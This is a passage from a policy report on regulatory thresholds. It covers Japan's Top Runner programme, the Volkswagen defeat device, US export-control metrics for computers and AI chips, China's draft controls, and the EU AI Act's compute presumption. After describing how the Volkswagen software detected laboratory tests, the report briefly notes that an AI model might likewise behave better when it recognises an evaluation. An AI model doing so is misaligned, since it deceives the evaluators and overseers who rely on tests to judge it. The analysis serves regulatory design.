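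A range allows for plants that cannot achieve the best result because of their age or fuel, but it also lets a permit authority set the weakest limit for every plant. A 2024 amendment to the Industrial Emissions Directive requires authorities to set the strictest limit within the range that each plant can achieve. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write this into national law. Authorities can still grant exceptions where the cost of compliance would be disproportionate to the benefit.

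### A Top Runner target, step by step

Japan applies the best-performer idea to products. Its earlier efficiency standards had achieved little, partly because officials seldom revised them and set them mostly by negotiating with industry. The Top Runner programme replaced them in 1999. It began with 11 products and covered 23 by 2009. An invented category of refrigerator shows how it works:

1. A committee of academics and of industry and consumer representatives surveys the market. It finds five models, which use 300, 320, 350, 380 and 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The first is the top runner.
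2. The committee estimates how much technology will improve by a target year, usually three to ten years away. If it expects a 10% saving, the target is 300 × 0.9 = 270 kilowatt-hours.
3. In the target year, the ministry checks the average of everything each manufacturer sells. Suppose one company sells 60,000 refrigerators that use 250 kilowatt-hours and 40,000 that use 300. Its average is (60,000 × 250 + 40,000 × 300) ÷ 100,000 = 270, so it passes.
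4. If the company misses the target, the minister can publicise the failure, order it to improve and finally penalise it, as *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* explains. Companies with small sales are exempt.
5. The committee later surveys the market again and sets a new target.

According to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*, averaging lets a manufacturer keep selling some less efficient products for commercial reasons. This works for electricity because savings from one product offset waste from another, but it would not work for a ceiling on dangerous AI abilities, because harmless models do not reduce the risk from a dangerous one.

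Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) reports improvements of 48.8% for petrol cars between 1995 and 2010, 32.3% for some air conditioners between 1997 and 2007, and 43.0% for refrigerators between 2005 and 2010. The ministry says these gains exceeded expectations. The figures don't show how much of the improvement the programme caused, because nobody knows what manufacturers would have done without it, and the first two periods began before it existed. The refrigerator figure is better evidence because the programme was in place for the whole period.

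### The incentive to hold back

A best-performer rule can discourage a company from releasing a better product. Suppose the leading refrigerator maker has a 240 kilowatt-hour model ready just before the survey. Launching it would set the target at 216 instead of 270, and the company would have to improve its own cheaper models to match. It could avoid that expense by waiting a few months.

The incentive to hide a better product isn't always strong. A leader whose whole range is efficient may welcome a strict target, because its rivals have further to go. It also loses sales for as long as it hides the product. Japanese committees can leave unusual technology out of the calculation, as they did with hybrid cars, so an inventor doesn't automatically set the target for everybody. The American method removes much of the incentive because the EPA doesn't have to recalculate its minimum, so a plant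 that improves later won't automatically tighten the limit. However, the limit can then stay the same for decades. Anyone who wants a relative floor in an AI contract has to make the same choice between a floor that moves and a supplier's freedom to improve without raising it.

### Cars designed for the test

All these limits depend on a measurement. For decades, European regulators measured fuel use by running cars on laboratory rollers through a set pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. The cycle lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration, and reached 120 kilometres an hour only briefly. Manufacturers could legally prepare the car, for example with a fully charged battery and well-chosen tyres, and they tuned engines to do well at the speeds in the cycle.

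The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Real-world consumption was about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above it for those sold in 2017. Driving habits alone can't plausibly explain a gap that grew this much. Carmakers achieved much of the official improvement by exploiting weaknesses in the test, so a government that taxed cars by their official figures was partly rewarding them for doing so.

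Volkswagen went further and broke the law by using a defeat device, which is equipment or software that weakens pollution controls in normal driving. Both the US and the EU prohibited such devices, with limited exceptions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on when these readings matched a laboratory test, and turned them down on the road. An AI model might similarly behave better when it recognises an evaluation.

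The ICCT discovered this when it paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in the US. It expected them to be cleaner than those sold in Europe because US limits were stricter. The researchers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They first ran each car on rollers in a Californian government laboratory. They then put a portable analyser in the boot, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove through cities, over hills and along motorways. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

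Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly route. Although the study tested only three cars, the comparison was strong because the researchers measured the same vehicles in both settings, and the BMW's results showed that a diesel could comply outside the laboratory.

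The study, published in 2014, showed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but Californian officials then found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted using the software in September 2015, when regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Refusing to certify one company's new models was a penalty that regulators could easily carry out, unlike the 1975 threat to close the whole industry.

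### Testing on the road

The EU changed both tests. From September 2017 it phased in a new laboratory cycle for fuel use and emissions, which lasts 30 minutes, covers twice the distance of the old one and reaches 131 kilometres an hour. It also began to require a road test for nitrogen oxides and particles, in which a technician drives the car for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic with a portable analyser attached. Because the route and traffic vary, the test is much harder for software to recognise.

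At first, a diesel on the road was allowed to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The EU later reduced the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams. Researchers who measured the exhaust of passing traffic in European cities found that diesels approved under the road test emitted far less nitrogen oxide than earlier models.

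The fuel gap has proved harder to close. The ICCT found that real consumption in Germany was about 8% above the new official figures for cars sold in 2018, but 14% above them for cars sold in 2022. Manufacturers were apparently learning how to get low figures from the new test cycle too. The EU has required new cars to record their own fuel use since 2021. In a 2024 report on cars first registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel models used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official carbon dioxide figures, mainly because owners charged them less often than the test assumed. The ICCT and Commission figures come from different samples, so they don't show a single trend, but both show a remaining gap that is smaller than the 39% under the old cycle, at least for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

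The official figure for fuel use still comes from the laboratory, so it lacks the protection against tuning cars for the test that the nitrogen oxide figure has. On-board records of fuel use could provide that protection, because a manufacturer can't easily tune a car for every journey its customers make. The EU has already used these records to lower its assumption about how much plug-in hybrids drive on electricity.

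European regulators now also check cars after sale. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. The Euro 7 regulation of 2024 leaves most exhaust limits for cars unchanged but extends how long they apply, to as much as ten years or 200,000 kilometres. It set start dates of 29 November 2026 for new types of car and 29 November 2027 for all new cars.

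## How export controls measured computers and chips, 1993 to 2026

The United States requires exporters to get a licence before selling powerful computers or chips to countries such as China, because a machine that helps design aircraft can also help design nuclear weapons. The rule puts a ceiling on the capability of hardware that can be sold to those countries without a licence. Unlike emissions limits, which grew stricter as cars improved, this ceiling had to be raised over time, because ordinary computers became faster every year and more of them crossed any fixed line. Officials have defined the ceiling in three different units since the early 1990s, and each unit left out something that later mattered.

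### A formula for supercomputers

From 1991 to 2006 the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), which issues export licences, reprinted the formula in the rule that replaced it for computers. In outline, it works like this:

1. Find the peak number of operations each processor can perform per second, in millions.
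2. Multiply this by 1/3 + bits/96, where "bits" is the length of the numbers the processor works on. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
3. Add up the processors, counting the fastest in full and the rest at a discount. Processors that share memory generally count at 75%.

Suppose a computer has four 64-bit processors that share memory, and each can perform 1,000 million operations a second. It scores 1,000 + 0.75 × 3,000 = 3,250 MTOPS. The score is theoretical because it uses the maximum speed in the manufacturer's specifications, so an exporter can calculate it without running a program.

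In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporting a computer to these countries required a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers and from 2,000 MTOPS for possible military customers. In August 2000 a single threshold of 28,000 replaced both. The threshold had reached 85,000 by the end of 2001, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

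Frequent revision also caused mistakes. A separate clause exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from one kind of licence review. Officials raised the main threshold several times but repeatedly overlooked the 500 MTOPS limit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

The formula rated one computer at a time, but buyers could connect many small computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The licensing threshold was still only 28,000 MTOPS after the increase of August 2000. A Chinese laboratory that needed a licence to buy a 30,000 MTOPS computer could therefore build a cluster more than twice as powerful from parts that required no licence.

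The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". The advisory committee considered three other ways to measure a computer, and GAO found that none would solve the problem. Even a better formula for a single machine would not account for the computing power a buyer could get by connecting a hundred of them.

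However, officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A commercial supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between processors and storage, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of this by hand. The licensing threshold may therefore have slowed some weapons programmes even after clusters exceeded it in theoretical performance.

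### The servers that only one company made

Congress had tried to stop presidents from raising the threshold carelessly. A 1997 law required a report on every increase, covering whether foreign companies sold computers between the old and new levels, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security.

The report behind the 190,000 MTOPS threshold relied mostly on the availability of comparable computers. It predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be easy to buy by early 2002, and it listed ten manufacturers from the United States, Europe and Japan. If China could buy such a server from a French or Japanese company, American companies would lose sales because of an American licence requirement that didn't protect anyone.

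GAO contacted all ten companies. In May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. Others had no plans to introduce one in 2002, or no plans to make one at all, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. A market research firm found that manufacturers had shipped none in the first quarter of the year.

The prediction had come from industry. A trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a higher threshold in August 2001. Commerce officials told GAO they had not studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The companies had fairly little at stake, since in 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China.

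The report said much less about military uses, although Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs. In 2001 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new level on the market and on what it thought it could control.

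A threshold that rises with the market can end up no longer matching the danger that justified it. A nuclear weapons designer needed no more computing power in 2002 than in 1996, but the civilian threshold for tier 3 countries had risen 27-fold. A ceiling on AI abilities will have the same problem if it rises whenever ordinary models improve.

The State Department admitted that the president's report had gaps but defended the increase, arguing that clusters had made high-performance computing impossible to control effectively. The argument is serious because a licence requirement that buyers can easily get round costs money and achieves little. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. The government had evidence on both sides but didn't weigh it in the report to Congress.

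### A formula that stopped counting clusters

GAO reported in December 2000 that government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated, but the United States did not replace it until April 2006. Part of the difficulty was that, as Commerce told GAO in 2002, the president could change the MTOPS threshold, but dropping the measure would require a change in statute.

By then ordinary processors had extra circuits for video and sound that performed many operations on short numbers. MTOPS counted these operations, so it overstated an ordinary computer's value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably understated the value of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. The government considered these machines much more important for national security than ordinary computers.

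The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

Adjusted Peak Performance = the sum, over all processors, of weight × operations per cycle × clock frequency

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted floating-point operations per second. Computers above 0.75 WT needed a licence for export to countries such as China.

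*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) gives the example of a server with four ordinary processors, each performing two operations per cycle at 2.6 gigahertz, or 2.6 billion cycles a second. Each processor performs 2 × 2.6 billion = 5.2 billion operations a second, which is 0.0052 teraflops. Weighted by 0.3, the four processors give the server a score of 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624 WT, less than a hundredth of the limit.

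If a buyer joins 256 of these servers with standard Ethernet cables, the resulting 1,024-processor cluster still scores 0.00624 WT under the guide because only the fastest single server counts. The Cray XT3 supercomputer connected processors of the same speed through a specially designed network, so all of them counted. With 1,024 processors, it scored about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit.

The government had stopped trying to control ordinary clusters, acknowledging that Chinese clusters already appeared on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. It concentrated on specialised machines that foreign buyers could not easily copy. This approach was more realistic than the 2002 increase and had better evidence behind it, because the Defense and Energy departments had run benchmark tests in 2004 and compared the results with the computers they bought and used.

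In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed the new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members accepted it unanimously that December. The 2002 increase, by contrast, had broken with the other members, who had kept their threshold at 28,000 MTOPS.

### Redesigned AI chips

Adjusted Peak Performance suits simulations of weather or explosions, where small rounding errors can build up. A neural network can usually tolerate less precise numbers, so AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The 2006 formula excluded these short operations because officials considered them a distortion. A chip that could not do 64-bit arithmetic would therefore score zero, however useful it was for AI.

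In October 2022 the United States introduced a separate control on AI chips. A chip fell under it if it met both of these conditions:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. A chip that performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score at either length.

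Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% above the limit. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit. Officials had apparently set both limits with this chip in mind.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a licence. It then made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

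The limit on connections made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting. But engineers can write software that keeps the chips working during the exchange. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

A second chip rule, in October 2023, dropped the connection speed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the government described the package as closing loopholes. The score now had a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a second measure joined it:

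performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density measure prevents a company from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP threshold, that a customer could reconnect. Officials wanted to avoid repeating the clustering problem. For data-centre chips, the rule combined the two measures as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
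| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lighter |
| Anything lower | | Not covered |

The rule now clearly covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H20, that it did not cover. The H20 performed 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area was 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just below 3.2.

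| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

The three redesigns were not equally successful for Nvidia's customers, though people often cite all of them as proof that numerical limits fail. The A800 lost no arithmetic speed, so the 2022 rule missed most of what it was meant to restrict. To stay under the later ceiling, Nvidia gave the H20 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, which is roughly what that ceiling was meant to achieve.

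The H20 still had fast memory, which TPP does not measure. It could read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. When a trained model answers a question, the chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them. The government imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025 by letter to Nvidia, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

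The 2023 rule was also too broad. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exceeded the rule's threshold of 4,800, and the company released a slightly slower version for China.

### A line drawn around the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this change into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but they now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

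Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the TPP and memory speed of both chips. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its memory speed is 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, only 1% below the limit, and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is still subject to the presumption of refusal.

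The rule gives the H200 and MI325X as examples, and its numerical limits fit them so closely that they almost amount to naming the chips. The limits are still more practical than names because they also cover equivalent chips from other companies and any weaker chip.

The drafters had learned from the earlier redesigns, and they limited memory speed, which was the H20's main strength. Exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The total TPP exported to China may not exceed half the total that the supplier has shipped to American customers in the same product. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so none could be exported under this limit. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the chip must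 also have been on sale in the United States by 13 January 2026.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. China also required import licences, so the American limit determined which chips Nvidia could apply to sell but not how many China would accept. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

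### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. None of the formulas addressed this, because they rated chips regardless of who used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries.

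"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A customer reaches this with about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or about 333 B200s. Because the limit counts total computing power, splitting the work among many weak chips doesn't avoid it. The limit will need raising, like any fixed ceiling.

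The total includes "linked data centres" that share work and data as one system. An American rule now counts what many machines can do together, whatever kind of cable connects them, more than 25 years after the advisory committee warned about clusters. Companies may look for ways around this too. In a client alert on the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers.

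The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the government considers them less dangerous. The exemption reduces over-inclusion, but a regulator cannot tell from a chip's specifications whether it is being used to recommend products or to train a language model. Enforcement will depend on what data centres know about their customers and are willing to report.

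Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February to get a licence.

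### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its own list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Across all fields, it would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The AI entries described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) identify technology in several ways:

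- by what went into it, such as the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data;
- by function and field of use, such as AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work;
- by physical design, such as the methods for designing 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, which place several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base or stack them.

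None of these entries needs a performance score, so faster chips and better models will not make them outdated the way the 28,000 MTOPS threshold became outdated. However, a foreign customer may be unable to tell whether a developer trained its model on sensitive state data. Two equally capable models could also be treated differently because of their training data, which makes sense if China's aim is to protect the data but would be a poor way to control ability.

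The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption resembles the American test of foreign availability, since requiring a licence for something anyone can download makes little sense, but it is much easier to apply. An official can find a published paper in minutes, whereas the American government in 2001 had to predict what ten companies would sell the following year. Open-source exports would still need a licence, though through a simpler procedure, so developers could not escape the controls by publishing everything.

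The draft would cover a restricted model that a company installs abroad, but not one that foreign customers use through a website, an app or a programming interface. A customer who only sends questions to a model never receives the technology inside it. The American rule of November 2026 covers remote use because it has a different purpose. A Chinese company that rents a chip gets the computing power even if it never holds the chip.

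The Chinese list is still a draft, but exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

### Certainty, speed and allies

Numerical thresholds give companies certainty. Nvidia could calculate the H20's status before manufacturing it, and an independent laboratory can check the result. If the 2022 rule had instead covered any chip "useful for training advanced AI", Nvidia might never have risked selling the A800, which would have served the government's purpose, but the maker of a gaming card would have had to guess whether the rule applied to it. The certainty that helps honest companies comply also shows companies exactly how far they can go. Drafters cannot avoid this, but they can choose a measure that a company cannot reduce without also reducing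 the ability at issue. TPP met this standard much better than connection speed, at least for training.

Governments can also change a number quickly. The new rule came 38 days after the president's announcement about the H200, partly because American law exempts export controls from the usual public comment period. Changing what the number measures generally takes longer. The 2023 rule came a year after the one it corrected, and replacing MTOPS took more than five years from GAO's warning.

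Much of that difference arose because the MTOPS replacement needed the agreement of dozens of governments, while the United States wrote its 2022 and 2023 chip rules on its own. A formula makes agreement easier, because officials in Tokyo and Washington can calculate the same score from the same brochure. But a government that wants its allies to apply the same threshold has to wait for them, and if it acts alone, foreign competitors may be free to sell what its own companies cannot. In 2002 the mismatch favoured American exporters, who could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence, while their competitors needed one above 28,000.

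Lobbying is harder to defend against. A trade group's letter led to the 2002 increase, and Reuters reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler's public position, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, is that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". That is true of any fixed ceiling, but it gives no basis for deciding how far to raise one.

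Companies would also lobby over a vague standard, and outsiders would find it harder to see the result. GAO could test the case for 190,000 MTOPS by contacting ten manufacturers because the claim was specific. The 1997 law required the right evidence, but the government raised the threshold without providing it, and GAO could only suggest that Congress insist on full compliance before the next change. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its explanation describes safeguards against military use in some detail, but contains no estimate of what a Chinese weapons laboratory could do with an H200 if those safeguards failed.

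## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and relative capability test

American export controls rate a chip by the operations it can perform each second. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead counts the operations used to train a model, and presumes that the model is highly capable if the total exceeds a fixed threshold. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. The underlying test is relative, comparing the model with the most advanced models of the day.

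### Two classes of model

The Act's lower class is the general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The definition contains no number, so a small company could have trouble telling whether its model qualified. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore added an indicative criterion. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

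Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them only for research.

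In exceptional cases, the definition of a general-purpose model overrides the compute threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if it can handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

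The upper class is general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for serious dangers and reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The literal definition covers only the leading model and its equals. The Commission reads it as covering any model "amongst" the most advanced, and expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

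Like any capability test, this one needs a finished model, and *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities only once it is on the market. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

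### Calculating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict each next token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute would be 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2% above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

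The company can also calculate the total from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of their peak, 8,000 of them would perform about 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the larger training run in about 37 days.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues applied the simple formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The result was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation gave. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

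The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The company with 16 trillion tokens could therefore honestly report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. The total includes all computation that improves the model before release, including later fine-tuning and generating private training data. If the developer has a model write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

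### Rebutting the presumption

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they can learn this before training starts.

When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that its model is an exception. Its best evidence would be benchmark results, or forecasts of them, well below those of the leading models. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company whose model was trained with 1.02 × 10^25 operations has an easier case than one whose model used ten times that amount. The burden of proof is on the company, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the law already requires companies to manage the risks of models in the upper class. The extra duties apply while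 the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

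The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no similar review for a model that entered the class through its compute, because the developer has to present its arguments with the notification. The relative test can therefore exempt a new model that is less capable than the leading ones, but apparently not an older model that they have since overtaken.

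### Why a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that required 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023 would need about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. The true rate is uncertain. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, and Erben and colleagues note that efficiency experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive.

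DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model trained on export-compliant H800 chips, shows the effect. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3, released five months after the Llama model, beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

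Developers have mostly used such savings to train larger models. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the threshold had grown at that rate from December 2023, it would reach between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

The Commission would have to lower the threshold about 23-fold over those three years to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it by a factor of 64 to 125 to keep singling out the leading models. The Act's relative definition favours raising it, which makes sense if the purpose is to examine new abilities when they first appear. Erben and colleagues add that an ability may become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. But as with the supercomputer threshold of 2002, a dangerous ability doesn't become safe just because newer models can do more.

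Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability. Suppose a "teacher" model with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a "student" with 20 billion parameters. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, so producing the data requires 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student requires another 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about half the threshold. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total would be the same whether that was 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. They have a practical reason to leave it out, because nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the teacher's training contributed to the student's abilities.

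The total also excludes compute spent on answering, because it covers only computation before release. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before it answers, it uses 2 × 10^16, and it may solve a problem that it would otherwise have got wrong. The total does include the training that teaches a model to reason in this way, but that can take relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it made up roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

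### Versions and modifications

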